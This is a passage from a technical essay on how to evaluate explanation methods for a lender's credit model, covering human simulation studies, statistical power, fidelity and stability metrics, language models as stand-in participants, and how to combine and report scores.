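A simulation test for the lender could work like this:

1. Publish the hypotheses, the main measure, the group sizes and the rules for excluding participants before collecting any data. With several explainers and tasks, it is otherwise easy to report only the comparison that turned out best.
2. Assign each participant at random to one explainer or to a control group that sees the same applicants and model scores without explanations.
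3. Let participants practise by predicting scores and then seeing the model's answers. Baer and colleagues used 20 practice trials.
4. Test them on new applicants without showing the model's answers.

The control group must have access to the model's output during practice. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a study in which anaesthetists did better with a model and SHAP explanations than with neither. The study couldn't show whether the explanations had added anything to the model's predictions.

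Explanations can also reveal the answer. Explanation A's attributions add up to the model's score, so people can get the right answer by adding them, without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal avoided this in their forward test by explaining only the practice examples. But the test then partly measures memory, and some participants found it hard to remember what they had learned. A suite that shows explanations during the test can check for leaks by giving some people the explanations without the applicants' files and seeing whether they can still predict the model's output.

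People can also use prior knowledge to score well without understanding the model. The neural network in the Adult Income test was 83.5% accurate, so a person who knew everyone's true income could predict its output 83.5% of the time without knowing how it worked. Hase and Bansal therefore chose examples so that the model was right on half of them, which reduces this strategy's accuracy to 50%. Kim and colleagues hid the names of the classes for the same reason. A control group would then have had no information to base its answers on, so they compared their results with chance.

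Participants should also resemble the people who will read the explanations. Lay participants are suitable for testing refusal letters, since most applicants aren't experts. They can't stand in for doctors, who may notice that an explanation is medically implausible or fill in what it leaves out.

### What it costs and what it can detect

Testing five explainers and a control in each of four domains requires 24 groups, or 1,200 participants at 50 per group. Baer and colleagues paid each participant £3 for an estimated 20 minutes. At that rate, the total is £3,600 before the recruitment platform's fees. Short tasks can cost less. For example, Kim and colleagues paid 50 people a total of $70 for one Grad-CAM study. They consider the time and expertise needed to design a study a bigger obstacle than the payments.

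Small effects would still be hard to find. With $n$ people per group and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between participants' scores, the smallest difference that a one-tailed test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting is

$$(1.645 + 0.842)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Baer and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 17.3 percentage points, which gives 8.6 points for groups of 50. In practice, the standard deviation reached 23.7 in one of their groups. The suite would also make 20 comparisons between an explainer and a control, so about one would look significant by chance at the 5% level. Correcting for this requires a stricter threshold:

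| Standard deviation | One comparison | Corrected for 20 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 17.3 points | 8.6 points | 12.6 points |
| 23.7 points | 11.8 points | 17.3 points |

The largest gain in Hase and Bansal's table was 11.3 points, so an experiment of this size could easily miss an effect that large. Making the control group larger helps a little, because every explainer in the domain is compared with it. Putting 95 of the 300 people in each domain in the control group and 41 in each of the others lowers the 8.6 points to 8.0 without adding participants. Adding questions would help less than adding participants, because with 20 questions luck produces a standard deviation of only about 10 points, and the rest of the variation comes from real differences between people.

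Experts cost far more than lay participants. The 300 lay participants in one domain would cost £900 for 100 hours of work. At an assumed rate of £150 an hour, the same number of medical specialists would cost £15,000, and few hospitals could spare them. Researchers who study professionals therefore have a few people review many cases. Amarasinghe and colleagues had three analysts complete 3,500 reviews across seven conditions. This shows precisely how those three work, but gives little evidence of whether other analysts would respond the same way.

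### Comparing comprehension across domains

Raw comprehension scores aren't comparable across domains because chance levels differ, as they do for computed scores. A score of 70% also means little if people without explanations score 70% too, which is roughly what happened on the Adult Income table. The simplest common scale is the percentage-point gain over the no-explanation control.

Equal gains can still differ in importance, since going from 90% to 95% halves the errors while going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of them. One solution is to report the relative gain, which is the gain as a share of the largest gain possible. This is the same correction as for chance on the top-five test, with the control group's score as the chance level. Another is the odds ratio, which divides the odds of a correct answer with an explanation by the odds without one. Applied to LIME in Hase and Bansal's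 experiment, with the average score before explanations as the control, the three scales give these results:

| Scale | Film reviews | Adult Income |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 1.0 | 11.3 |
| Relative gain | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Odds ratio | 1.04 | 1.88 |

Relative gain becomes unreliable when the control group does very well. If that group scores 95%, a two-point improvement, which could easily be noise, becomes a relative gain of 0.40. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used odds ratios for accuracy across their five datasets, estimated with a statistical model that also accounts for differences between analysts and in case difficulty. Tasks with numerical answers, like apartment prices, need a different measure, such as the percentage by which explanations reduce average error compared with the control group.

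Testing whether an explainer helps more in one domain than another takes more people than testing whether it helps at all. The comparison uses four groups instead of two, which raises the smallest detectable difference from 8.6 to 12.2 points. Lowering it to 8.6 again would require 100 people per group and cost £7,200.

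## Whether computed scores can replace tests with people

A lender could avoid the cost of testing people if it could infer their comprehension from a fidelity score or have software answer the test questions. Either method works only if its scores rise and fall with what people can do.

### Changing only the fidelity

Baer and colleagues tested the link between fidelity and comprehension directly. They report that three earlier experiments compared correct explanations with deliberately wrong ones. Those experiments measured how accurately people worked with an AI system, so the effects could have come from changes in trust. Baer and colleagues instead varied fidelity in steps and measured forward simulation.

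Their 200 participants looked at curves of 200 points each. Every curve was a random walk with a 30-point-wide peak (class A) or valley (class B) added at a random position. The random walk had its own peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people couldn't easily tell which one determined the class. A heatmap highlighted the relevant stretch of the curve but didn't show which class was correct, so participants still had to examine the shape underneath.

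Baer and colleagues lowered fidelity by sliding the highlighted stretch sideways until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the true feature. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike in all four groups. After the practice trials, participants predicted the class of 20 new curves with the heatmap still visible. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap with the true feature | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
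|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Accuracy clearly fell between 85% and 70%. Between 70% and 55% there was no significant drop, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of 10 points or more. They interpret this pattern as a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which further errors make little difference.

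The lack of a drop at the bottom is weaker evidence for a threshold than it seems. The 70% group scored only 4.4 points above chance, so a further drop of 10 points would have put people below chance. The two drops higher up were similar in size, at 6.6 and 8.1 points, so a steady decline towards chance fits the data about as well as a threshold does.

Perfect fidelity did not guarantee comprehension either. With fully correct heatmaps, some participants predicted very well while others stayed near chance, and only 14 of 51 could name the rule. Across the four groups, 23 people described the highlighting but not the curve, which suggests that the format confused them.

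The experiment used no trained model and no real explainer. The simulated classifier always followed the rule, and the only error in the heatmaps was a sideways shift. Real explainers can also assign importance to several irrelevant features or get the direction of an effect wrong. There was no group without heatmaps, so the results can't show whether the 55% heatmaps were useless or actively misleading. An overlap of 85% doesn't correspond to a score of 0.85 on a removal test, so the lender can't use these figures as pass marks.

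The loan example shows one reason why a loss of fidelity may or may not matter to a reader. Suppose someone treats an explanation's attributions as weights, adds them up for each new applicant, and predicts a refusal if the total is above 0.5. There are 16 possible combinations of the four flags:

| Explanation | Attributions | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 16 of 16 |
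| A with small errors | 0.45, 0.3, 0.15, 0 | 16 of 16 |
| B | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0 | 12 of 16 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0.9 | 8 of 16 |
| None (predict approval for everyone) | none | 10 of 16 |

The small errors would worsen the infidelity score but wouldn't change any predicted decision. If the lender instead refused anyone above 0.42, the same errors would cause two wrong predictions. The score would be the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the lender's cutoff.

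### Comparing real explainers

Other studies test existing explainers on people and check whether the computed scores put them in the same order. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran the largest of those described here, with 1,150 participants and three image tasks:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The model relied on the background, such as snow, and the explanation should reveal this bias.
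- **Leaves.** The model separated two plant families that lay people can't easily tell apart, and the explanation should teach them how.
- **Foxes.** The model often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and the explanation should show why.

Each participant saw one explainer's heatmaps, no heatmaps, or a control heatmap that marked eye-catching areas without using the model. They studied five examples, predicted the model's output for seven new images without any explanation, and repeated this twice with new examples. Colin and colleagues divided each group's accuracy by that of the group without heatmaps, so a score above 1 means that the explanations helped:

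| Explainer | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad gave significant improvements on the husky and wolf task. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave them on the leaf task, and no explainer helped on the fox task. The rank correlation between the six explainers' scores on the first two tasks is about −0.1, so a fixed ranking of explainers couldn't predict usefulness on both, however it was computed.

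Colin and colleagues also calculated deletion scores for each explainer on each task. Explainers with higher fidelity were not generally more useful, and some of the least useful had the best deletion scores. But six explainers are too few to rule out a relationship. With six, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Detecting a true correlation of 0.6 with 80% power would take about 20 explainers, even if the study measured each one's usefulness without error.

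Such a comparison also can't isolate fidelity, because explainers differ in appearance as well. Grad-CAM produces smooth patches, while plain gradients produce scattered dots. If people learn more from Grad-CAM, that may be because it describes the model better or because patches are easier to see. The two effects can also cancel out, making a more faithful but messier heatmap seem no better than a tidy, inaccurate one. On the husky task, the most useful explainer was the one with the simplest heatmaps, measured by how well the image files compressed, but the leaf task showed no clear pattern.

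Colin and colleagues propose another reason for the failure on foxes. A heatmap shows which parts of the input the model used, but not which features of those parts mattered. If an ear is highlighted, the model could have responded to its length, shape or colour. In their data, explanations helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The same limitation may have hindered Baer and colleagues' participants, who had to work out for themselves that the peak or valley mattered. Improving a fidelity score wouldn't solve this problem, because the heatmap doesn't contain the missing information.

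Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, tested people and a model on the same masked photographs of faces. Each image showed only the pixels that one of three explainers ranked most important, and the share shown rose from 5% to 60% in ten steps. At each step, 62 participants and the model classified the faces as happy or angry. People did best with guided backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that keeps only positive signals, followed by LRP and then plain gradients. The model's results gave no clear ranking, and plain gradients sometimes came first.

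This is good evidence that the model's performance on masked images can't replace people's performance. It is weaker evidence about comprehension, because participants had to recognise an expression rather than predict the model's output. An explainer that traced the eyes and mouth could do well without revealing anything about the model.

Baer and colleagues summarise two further studies with similar results. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between computed metrics and the accuracy of people working with an image classifier. Participants often succeeded even when heatmaps highlighted the wrong place, probably because they could recognise the objects themselves. Kares and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of heatmap on ImageNet photographs using ratings, comprehension tasks and computed metrics. Which kind came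 out best depended on the form of evaluation.

A benchmark builder can separate fidelity from appearance by altering a single explainer's output. Explanations A and B, for example, are equally sparse and differ only in which flags receive which numbers. If one group reads A and another reads B in the same layout, any difference in comprehension beyond chance must come from how the numbers are assigned. Repeating the test with milder and more severe swaps would show how much fidelity matters for that lender's readers, which a comparison of LIME with SHAP cannot do.

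### Predicting how people rate explanations

Another approach is to train a model to imitate human judgements of explanations. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, built a dataset called PASTA for this purpose. It contains about 633,000 ratings of some 21,000 image explanations, with five people answering six questions about each. The ratings came from only 24 annotators, who gave about 26,000 each on average, so the dataset represents the tastes of very few people.

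The automated judge converts a picture of the heatmap into a list of numbers with an existing vision-language model, then uses a small neural network to predict the rating. Kazmierczak and colleagues tried four versions. The table compares the best one for each question with a single human annotator, using the rank correlation with the annotators' most common answer:

| Question | Best automated judge | One annotator |
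|---|---|---|
| Does it match how I would explain the image? | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Can it be trusted? | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Is it easy to understand? | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Could many different people understand it? | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| How much did it change after a slight alteration of the image? | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| How much did it change after a strong alteration? | 0.22 | 0.79 |

The human figures are somewhat inflated because each annotator's own answer helps determine the most common one. The automated judge's test was also demanding, since none of the test images or explainers appeared in its training data. But the judge is least accurate on ease of understanding and sensitivity to changes, which are closer to comprehension and stability than the questions it predicts best.

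Kazmierczak and colleagues checked their PASTA scores against an existing benchmark based on human judgements of three explainers. They describe the rankings as consistent, but the top two are reversed in the published numbers. RISE is ahead of Grad-CAM in the existing benchmark and slightly behind it in PASTA.

Optimising explanations for the automated judge's ratings also works badly. Kazmierczak and colleagues modified RISE, which builds heatmaps from random masks, to favour masks with high predicted ratings. When the predicted rating was the only goal, the heatmaps highlighted invented regions and left out others. The researchers warn that an explainer tuned this way would neglect the model's true behaviour.

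Even a score that imitated these annotators perfectly would predict their ratings, not how well people would do on a test of comprehension. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility from its utility, which is whether it helps someone achieve a goal. PASTA's first question measures plausibility, so a heatmap showing that a model recognises huskies by the snow would score badly on it. Yet heatmaps of this kind helped people predict the model's answers in Colin and colleagues' husky task.

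Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own understanding can differ widely from their ability to predict an AI's decisions. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 70% overlap, 40% still agreed, and with 55% overlap, 37% did, although hardly any of them could predict its decisions. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) when the heatmaps were fully correct, but mostly hardly at all when they weren't. A score that predicts ratings would therefore be least informative about the faulty explanations that a benchmark suite most needs to detect.

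### Language models as participants

A language model can take the comprehension test in place of a person. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (2025) proposes simulated users on the grounds that testing with real users is "not feasible" across so many kinds of user and task. It also mentions doubts about whether language models are viable proxies for people.

Much of this work uses counterfactual simulation. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models that explain their own answers. A person sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a related question. If the original question is "Could a cheetah outrun a car?", the follow-up might ask about a sports car. The explanation has high counterfactual simulatability if people can predict the follow-up answers. Chen and colleagues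 ran the test only with explanations, so it couldn't show how well people would have done without them. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to open-ended output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to compare a model's own explanations with feature attributions put into words.

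Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared language models with people and added the missing baseline of predictions made without explanations. Their 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes/no follow-up questions before and after seeing its explanations. Two language-model judges of different strength did the same task on a larger set of questions and explanations.

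| Predictor | Gain in accuracy from explanations |
|---|---|
| People | 2 points (61.4% to 63.4%) |
| Stronger judge | 15 to 16 points |
| Weaker judge | 30 to 32 points |

The results aren't directly comparable, because the judges' averages include explanations by two other models as well as GPT-4. The judges may also have been able to decline to answer, since the weaker one scored only 40.5% on one set of yes/no questions before it had explanations. Some of its gain may therefore come from answering more often. Even so, the gap is large enough that a lender relying on the judges could greatly overestimate how much explanations help.

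Hong and Roth say that explanations consistently improved accuracy for people as well as judges. But people's gain is within a margin of error of about five points, if their roughly 700 answers in each round were independent. Their accuracy rose on five of the seven kinds of follow-up question, stayed the same on one and fell slightly on another. The kind of question mattered far more than the explanation, with accuracy ranging from 36% to 82% before people saw any explanations. People's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

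On the questions that people answered, the judge's prediction matched theirs 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. If yes and no were equally common, chance agreement would be 50%, and the usual correction for chance would turn 60% into only 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some participants' comments suggest how explanations misled them. One person read an explanation comparing mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this explanation as persuasive but not enough to determine the answer. To predict how people respond, a stand-in would have to make the same kind of mistake.

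A language model can also pass the test without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's profession from a short biography. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the classifiers were right on half of the test examples, so a model that always gave the true answer would score only 50%. On several datasets, language models scored above 70% when given only the class names along with the texts to classify, with no examples or explanations. They must therefore have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, perhaps because the same texts misled both.

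Adding explanations changed few predictions. One explainer described the classifier's concept of a dentist with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another used "Dentistry" and "teeth", yet both averaged 71.2% on the biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. Explicitly telling the language model to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score. Explanations helped most clearly on a dataset of similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the language models could not easily solve the task on their own.

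Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class 1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues added a control explanation that only matched each hidden label to its real name. It contained no information about how the classifier worked, yet it beat every real explainer of its type, because the language model could use the names to solve the original task again.

Language models still need to be checked against people, even when they agree with each other. Three of the four models that Poché and colleagues tested agreed on about 85% of their predictions, but this may only be because they shared the same prior knowledge. The fourth, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, reversed the usual pattern of small gains from explanations. All four were small models that didn't reason step by step, and the study had no human participants. Larger models might use explanations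 better, but they might also solve the underlying task better and depend on explanations even less.

### What would justify a stand-in

A stand-in for people has to reproduce how much each explanation improves their accuracy, not just the answers they give. Suppose people's accuracy rises from 60% to 70% with LIME and stays at 60% with SHAP, while a language model scores 85% with either. The language model may agree with people on most questions, but its scores would wrongly suggest that the two explainers are equally useful. A stand-in should therefore be judged by the correlation, across explainers, between its gains and people's gains, each measured against their own accuracy without explanations.

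This correlation can't reach 1, because the human results contain noise. With 50 people per explainer and a standard deviation of 17.3 points between people, each average has a standard error of 2.4 points. If the true gains differ between explainers by a standard deviation of 4 points, then two separate groups of people would produce gains with an expected correlation of about

$$\frac{4^2}{4^2 + 2.4^2} \approx 0.73$$

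A computed score that matches people's results at 0.73 or more does so at least as well as a second group of people, so it would be a reasonable replacement for that group. A perfect replacement would reach about $\sqrt{0.73} \approx 0.85$.

This comparison must use explainers and datasets that were not used to build the stand-in, as PASTA's test did. It needs about 20 explainers to detect a correlation as strong as 0.6. With a control group, 50 people per group and £3 per person, that costs about £3,150 for one domain. A lender that wants to compare five explainers could test people directly for £900. Validating a stand-in therefore makes sense only for a suite that many organisations will use. Its developers would have to repeat the validation for each domain and type of reader, since Colin and colleagues' rankings changed from one task to the next.

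The validation should also include explanations that people are known to struggle with, which could be swapped attributions like B's, displaced heatmaps like Baer and colleagues', and very long lists of reasons. A language model can process forty reasons about as easily as two, so it may miss the main drawback of a long explanation. If people fail on these explanations and the stand-in succeeds, the stand-in is measuring the information in the explanation, not what readers can get out of it.

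A weaker stand-in could still reduce the number of participants needed. The suite would run it on every question, test people on a sample of the questions, and use their answers to correct the stand-in's average. If the correlation between its answers and people's is $\rho$, this reduces the number of human answers needed by at most a fraction $\rho^2$. A correlation of 0.8 would reduce the number by up to 64%. Hong and Roth's agreement of 60% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2, which would reduce it by no more than 4%.

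Language models can already replace people in the check for leaks, in which a reader sees the explanation without the applicant's file. If a model can still identify the lender's decision, the explanation leaks it, whether or not the model thinks like a person. Researchers can therefore run this check before recruiting participants.

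## Combining the scores and reporting the result

A lender that has measured fidelity, sparsity and stability separately still has to choose an explainer. Averaging the ranks looks fair, but for the refused applicant with all four flags it picks C, which always blames the telephone:

| Explainer | Fidelity rank | Sparsity rank | Stability rank | Mean rank | Mean normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
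| A | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.83 | 0.63 |
| B | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.50 | 0.20 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 | 0.49 |

The ranks come from the deletion area, the Gini index and the Jaccard index over three runs. C ranks first overall because its scores for sparsity and stability are perfect.

The last column averages scores instead of ranks. The scores are the deletion area, normalised so that a random order scores 0, the Gini index as a share of its maximum, and the Jaccard index corrected for chance. A now comes first because C's fidelity is far worse than random, which its rank of third out of three doesn't show. C still beats B by a wide margin, so better scaling doesn't solve the problem.

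Ranks also depend on which other explainers are compared. Suppose the lender adds the random explainer. It does worse than A on everything, so A's mean rank stays at 1.83. But it comes third on fidelity, which pushes C down to fourth and raises C's mean rank to 2.00. A now comes first, even though neither explanation has changed.

### When metrics for the same property disagree

Averaging can also mislead within a single property, because the result depends on which metrics are included. In LATEC's image results, occlusion ranks between 2nd and 16th of 17 methods on the 11 fidelity metrics. Its average rank is 14.3 on pixel flipping, insertion and deletion, but 2.7 on faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate and region perturbation, even though all six are established metrics.

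Klein and colleagues measured how common such disagreement is. For each explainer, model and dataset, they took the ranks from all the metrics for one property and tested whether they varied less than random ranks would. They used Levene's test, which compares the spread of two sets of numbers. On images, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, expected gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP. For occlusion, gradient × input, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT, they agreed more than random ranks would in only about 27% of cases.

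Even 27% may overstate the agreement, because it is an average weighted by the number of metrics, and the three sparsity metrics, which make up 15% of the total, almost always agreed. If they always agreed for these four explainers, the fidelity and stability metrics passed in only about 14% of cases. At the significance level that Klein and colleagues used, random ranks would pass 10% of the time. But failing the test doesn't prove that metrics disagree, because a test on six or eleven ranks can easily miss moderate agreement.

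On point clouds, the fidelity ranks varied almost as much as random ranks would. The standard deviation between the ranks averaged 2.9 and 3.0 for the two convolutional networks, compared with 3.2 for random ranks among the 11 explainers that run on those networks.

Some of the disagreement between metrics comes from how they alter the image. Region perturbation alters patches, as occlusion does, so it gives occlusion higher scores. Metrics that change a few pixels at a time give occlusion lower scores because it assigns one value to a whole patch. ROAD, which is designed to avoid unrealistic inputs, correlates negatively with pixel flipping, insertion and deletion. Averaging two metrics that rank explainers in opposite orders produces middling ranks that neither metric supports.

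Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics and keeping their results visible:

1. Take the median score over the inputs for each model and dataset, so that a few extreme scores can't dominate.
2. Average those medians for each metric, and rank the explainers on each metric separately.
3. Report the mean and median rank together with the standard deviation across metrics.

The standard deviation is the most useful addition, because it separates an explainer that ranks in the middle on every metric from one that ranks first on half of them and last on the rest. But the medians can hide serious failures, since an explainer that gives useless explanations to 40% of applicants can have the same median as one that works for everybody. Ranking then discards the size of the differences, so Katakam's five explainers on Adult Income, whose scores were within 0.007 of one another, would still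 get ranks from 1 to 5.

Adding more metrics doesn't necessarily add much evidence. If $m$ metrics have an average correlation of $r$ with each other, their mean is about as precise as the mean of

$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

independent metrics. Eleven metrics with an average correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent ones. Agreement can also come from a shared flaw, as with the three sparsity metrics that all ignore where a pixel is. The opposite problem occurs too: Schiller and colleagues used two metrics for whether added uncertainty shows up in an explanation, and the correlation between them was close to zero.

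Benchmark designers should therefore choose one main metric per property before testing, based on how people will use the explanation. They can also report other metrics as checks if those metrics work differently, but should count pixel flipping, insertion and deletion as one check because they work in similar ways.

### Ways to combine the properties

A weighted mean lets the lender give fidelity more importance. In the example, if sparsity and stability share the remaining weight equally, A beats C only when fidelity has more than 38% of the weight. Choosing 40% rather than 33% therefore changes the winner from C to A, yet few lenders could justify that choice. The underlying problem is that a weighted mean lets a good score on one property make up for a useless score on another, whereas a false reason is unacceptable in a refusal letter however stable the explanation is.

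Minimum standards prevent this. If the lender requires a deletion area below 0.45, the value for a random order, C is excluded because its area is 0.5625, and A leads B on the remaining measures. B passes with 0.4375, but it would fail a minimum standard for the two reasons given in the lender's letters, where it does worse than a random order.

It is also possible for every explainer to fail the minimum standards, whereas a ranking always puts one first. A's chance-corrected Jaccard index is 0.27, so a lender that requires 0.80 would have no acceptable explainer yet. It would have to increase the number of samples A uses and test again.

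Another option, which needs no weights, is to keep every explainer that isn't dominated. One explainer dominates another if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. Here A dominates B because it is better on fidelity and stability and equal on sparsity. But C survives because no explainer can beat a constant one on sparsity or stability. The method also eliminates fewer explainers as properties are added. With six explainers and unrelated scores, about 2.4 survive on average with two properties and 4.7 with four.

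These methods work best in sequence, with the minimum standards applied first, the dominated explainers removed next, and the lender choosing among the rest. The sequence should be repeated for each domain and type of reader. An explainer with a normalised fidelity of 0.9 in credit and 0.1 in medicine averages 0.5, which is far from its score in either domain.

### How certain the scores are

Agarwal and colleagues give a standard error for nearly every score in OpenXAI, and many round to 0.00. These errors cover only the variation between test inputs for one trained model of each type, so they would not show whether retraining the model changes the scores. Klein and colleagues also trained each model once. The OpenXAI tables give 1,000 test inputs for German Credit, which has only 1,000 rows including the training data, so the actual number must be smaller.

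If a suite tests $M$ trained models on the same $N$ applicants, with $R$ runs of the explainer each time, the standard error of the average score is roughly

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{inputs}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{models}}^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{seeds}}^2}{NMR}}$$

where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation due to that source. Suppose these are 0.20 for inputs, 0.03 for models and 0.10 for seeds, with one run per explanation:

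| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 200 applicants, 1 model | 0.034 |
| 2,000 applicants, 1 model | 0.030 |
| 200 applicants, 5 models | 0.020 |

Training four more models cuts the error by about 40%, while testing ten times as many applicants hardly reduces it. Schiller and colleagues similarly trained five models on different parts of each dataset and reported 95% intervals. Any two of those training sets shared three quarters of their data, so the intervals probably understate how much the results would vary with entirely new data.

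Comparisons between explainers should use the same applicants. Some applicants are hard for every explainer, and subtracting one explainer's score from another's for each applicant cancels out this shared difficulty. If two explainers' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.20 and their correlation is 0.8, the difference in mean scores has a standard error of 0.013 with 100 shared applicants, compared with 0.028 with a separate group of 100 for each explainer.

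The suite can test how reliable a ranking is by resampling the applicants and models many times and recording how often each explainer comes first. An explainer that comes first in 55% of the resamples isn't clearly the best.

Domains are hard to treat as a sample when a benchmark covers only a few. If an explainer's scores in three domains average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% interval for the average over all such domains runs from about 0 to 1. The scores support a separate finding for each domain tested, but almost no claim about any other domain.

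### Gaps between groups of people

An explainer can pass on average and still work less well for some applicants than for others. OpenXAI tests for this by comparing average scores for men and women. Agarwal and colleagues ran this test with PGU, which measures how much a model's output changes when noise is added to the features identified as unimportant in an explanation. They found disparities for several explainers, most notably gradient × input and SHAP on Adult Income.

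But a raw gap in PGU may come from the model. In a logistic regression, the effect of small noise is proportional to $p(1-p)$. If the model gives men an average probability of 0.3 and women 0.1, this factor is roughly 0.21 for men and 0.09 for women, so PGU would be over twice as high for men with any explainer. On this dataset, gradient × input and SHAP also have overall PGU scores nearly twice those of plain gradients, so the same proportional gap would look larger for them. Normalising each group's scores against the random explainer's scores for that group would remove most of this effect.

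In a broader comparison covering fidelity, sparsity and both kinds of stability, Dai and colleagues found significant gaps between demographic groups in 30 of 162 tests, compared with about eight expected by chance. At least one gap appeared in 20 of the 36 combinations of explainer, model and dataset. Half of those 20 had a gap on one metric and half on two, so a suite that checks only one property can miss gaps in the others.

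The overall pattern is stronger evidence than any single gap. Each test compared averages from five random splits of the data, and with five values per group the smallest p-value the test can normally produce is about 0.008. A Bonferroni correction for 162 tests would require a p-value of 0.0003, which no gap could have reached, however large. Ten splits would make it possible to reach that threshold, although overlapping splits aren't independent.

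An explainer can score equally across groups and still score badly. MAPLE had the fewest gaps between groups, in 1 of its 27 tests, but it was also the least repeatable explainer. The suite should therefore apply its minimum standards to each group as well as report the gap between groups.

### Tuning and hidden test sets

Most explainers have settings that someone has to choose. Suppose a developer tries eight equally good configurations, each scored with a standard error of 0.02, and reports the best score. The reported score will be about 0.03 too high on average, by luck. Developers can avoid this, as with predictive models, by choosing the settings on one set of applicants and running the final test once on another.

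Klein and colleagues adjusted the explainers by eye on five inputs per dataset to avoid tuning them on the metrics. With the settings they chose, LIME and Kernel SHAP used only 10 samples per explanation. A 224 by 224 pixel image divided into 16 by 16 pixel blocks has 196 blocks, so both explainers had to estimate 196 attributions from 10 altered images. Their poor fidelity ranks on images may therefore reflect the small number of samples as much as the methods themselves. The check on whether settings mattered covered only expected gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

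They also adjusted some metrics whose scores barely distinguished the explainers. They finished this before computing any rankings, so they could not have chosen adjustments to favour a particular explainer. But similar scores can be a finding in themselves, and adjusting a metric until the scores spread out could produce a ranking based on noise.

OpenXAI's test data and models are public, so a developer can tune an explainer on the same cases used to score it. With a hidden test set, the developer submits code and the organisers run it on applicants and models they haven't released. The code must be able to query the hidden model, and gradient methods must also read its gradients, so the organisers need to run the code without network access and return only summary scores. They should also limit submissions, because a developer who gets a score back every day can tune to the hidden set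 too.

The hidden applicants have to be new, because anyone can download the whole German Credit dataset and holding back part of it would achieve little. Hiding applicants also doesn't fix a poor metric, such as agreement with the model coefficients that OpenXAI treats as the correct explanation.

### What to report

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Its authors offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. The items fall into three groups:

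- **The question:** the model and the exact output being explained, what counts as one feature and how the display alters the numbers, and the baseline.
- **The method:** what replaces an absent feature, the path or sampling scheme, which axioms the explainer satisfies, and the number of samples, seeds and estimated error.
- **The evidence:** a sanity check, metrics of fidelity and stability, and the known failures that may apply.

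The usual sanity check replaces the model's learned weights with random ones. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the model learned.

The checklist's credit example shows how short such a report can be. It describes exact Tree SHAP values for a 14-feature model, computed using 1,000 reference applicants. It gives an infidelity of 0.012 and notes that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, which complicates the attributions for both. It includes no stability metric, although the checklist's text calls for at least one alongside fidelity. However, the summary table says "faithfulness or stability", so readers could reasonably disagree about whether the example complies.

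The checklist has no items for sparsity or comprehension scores, or for the scores of random and constant explainers, without which an infidelity of 0.012 is hard to interpret. A four-property suite should add these, along with results for each demographic group, the number of trained models, and every configuration the developers tried.

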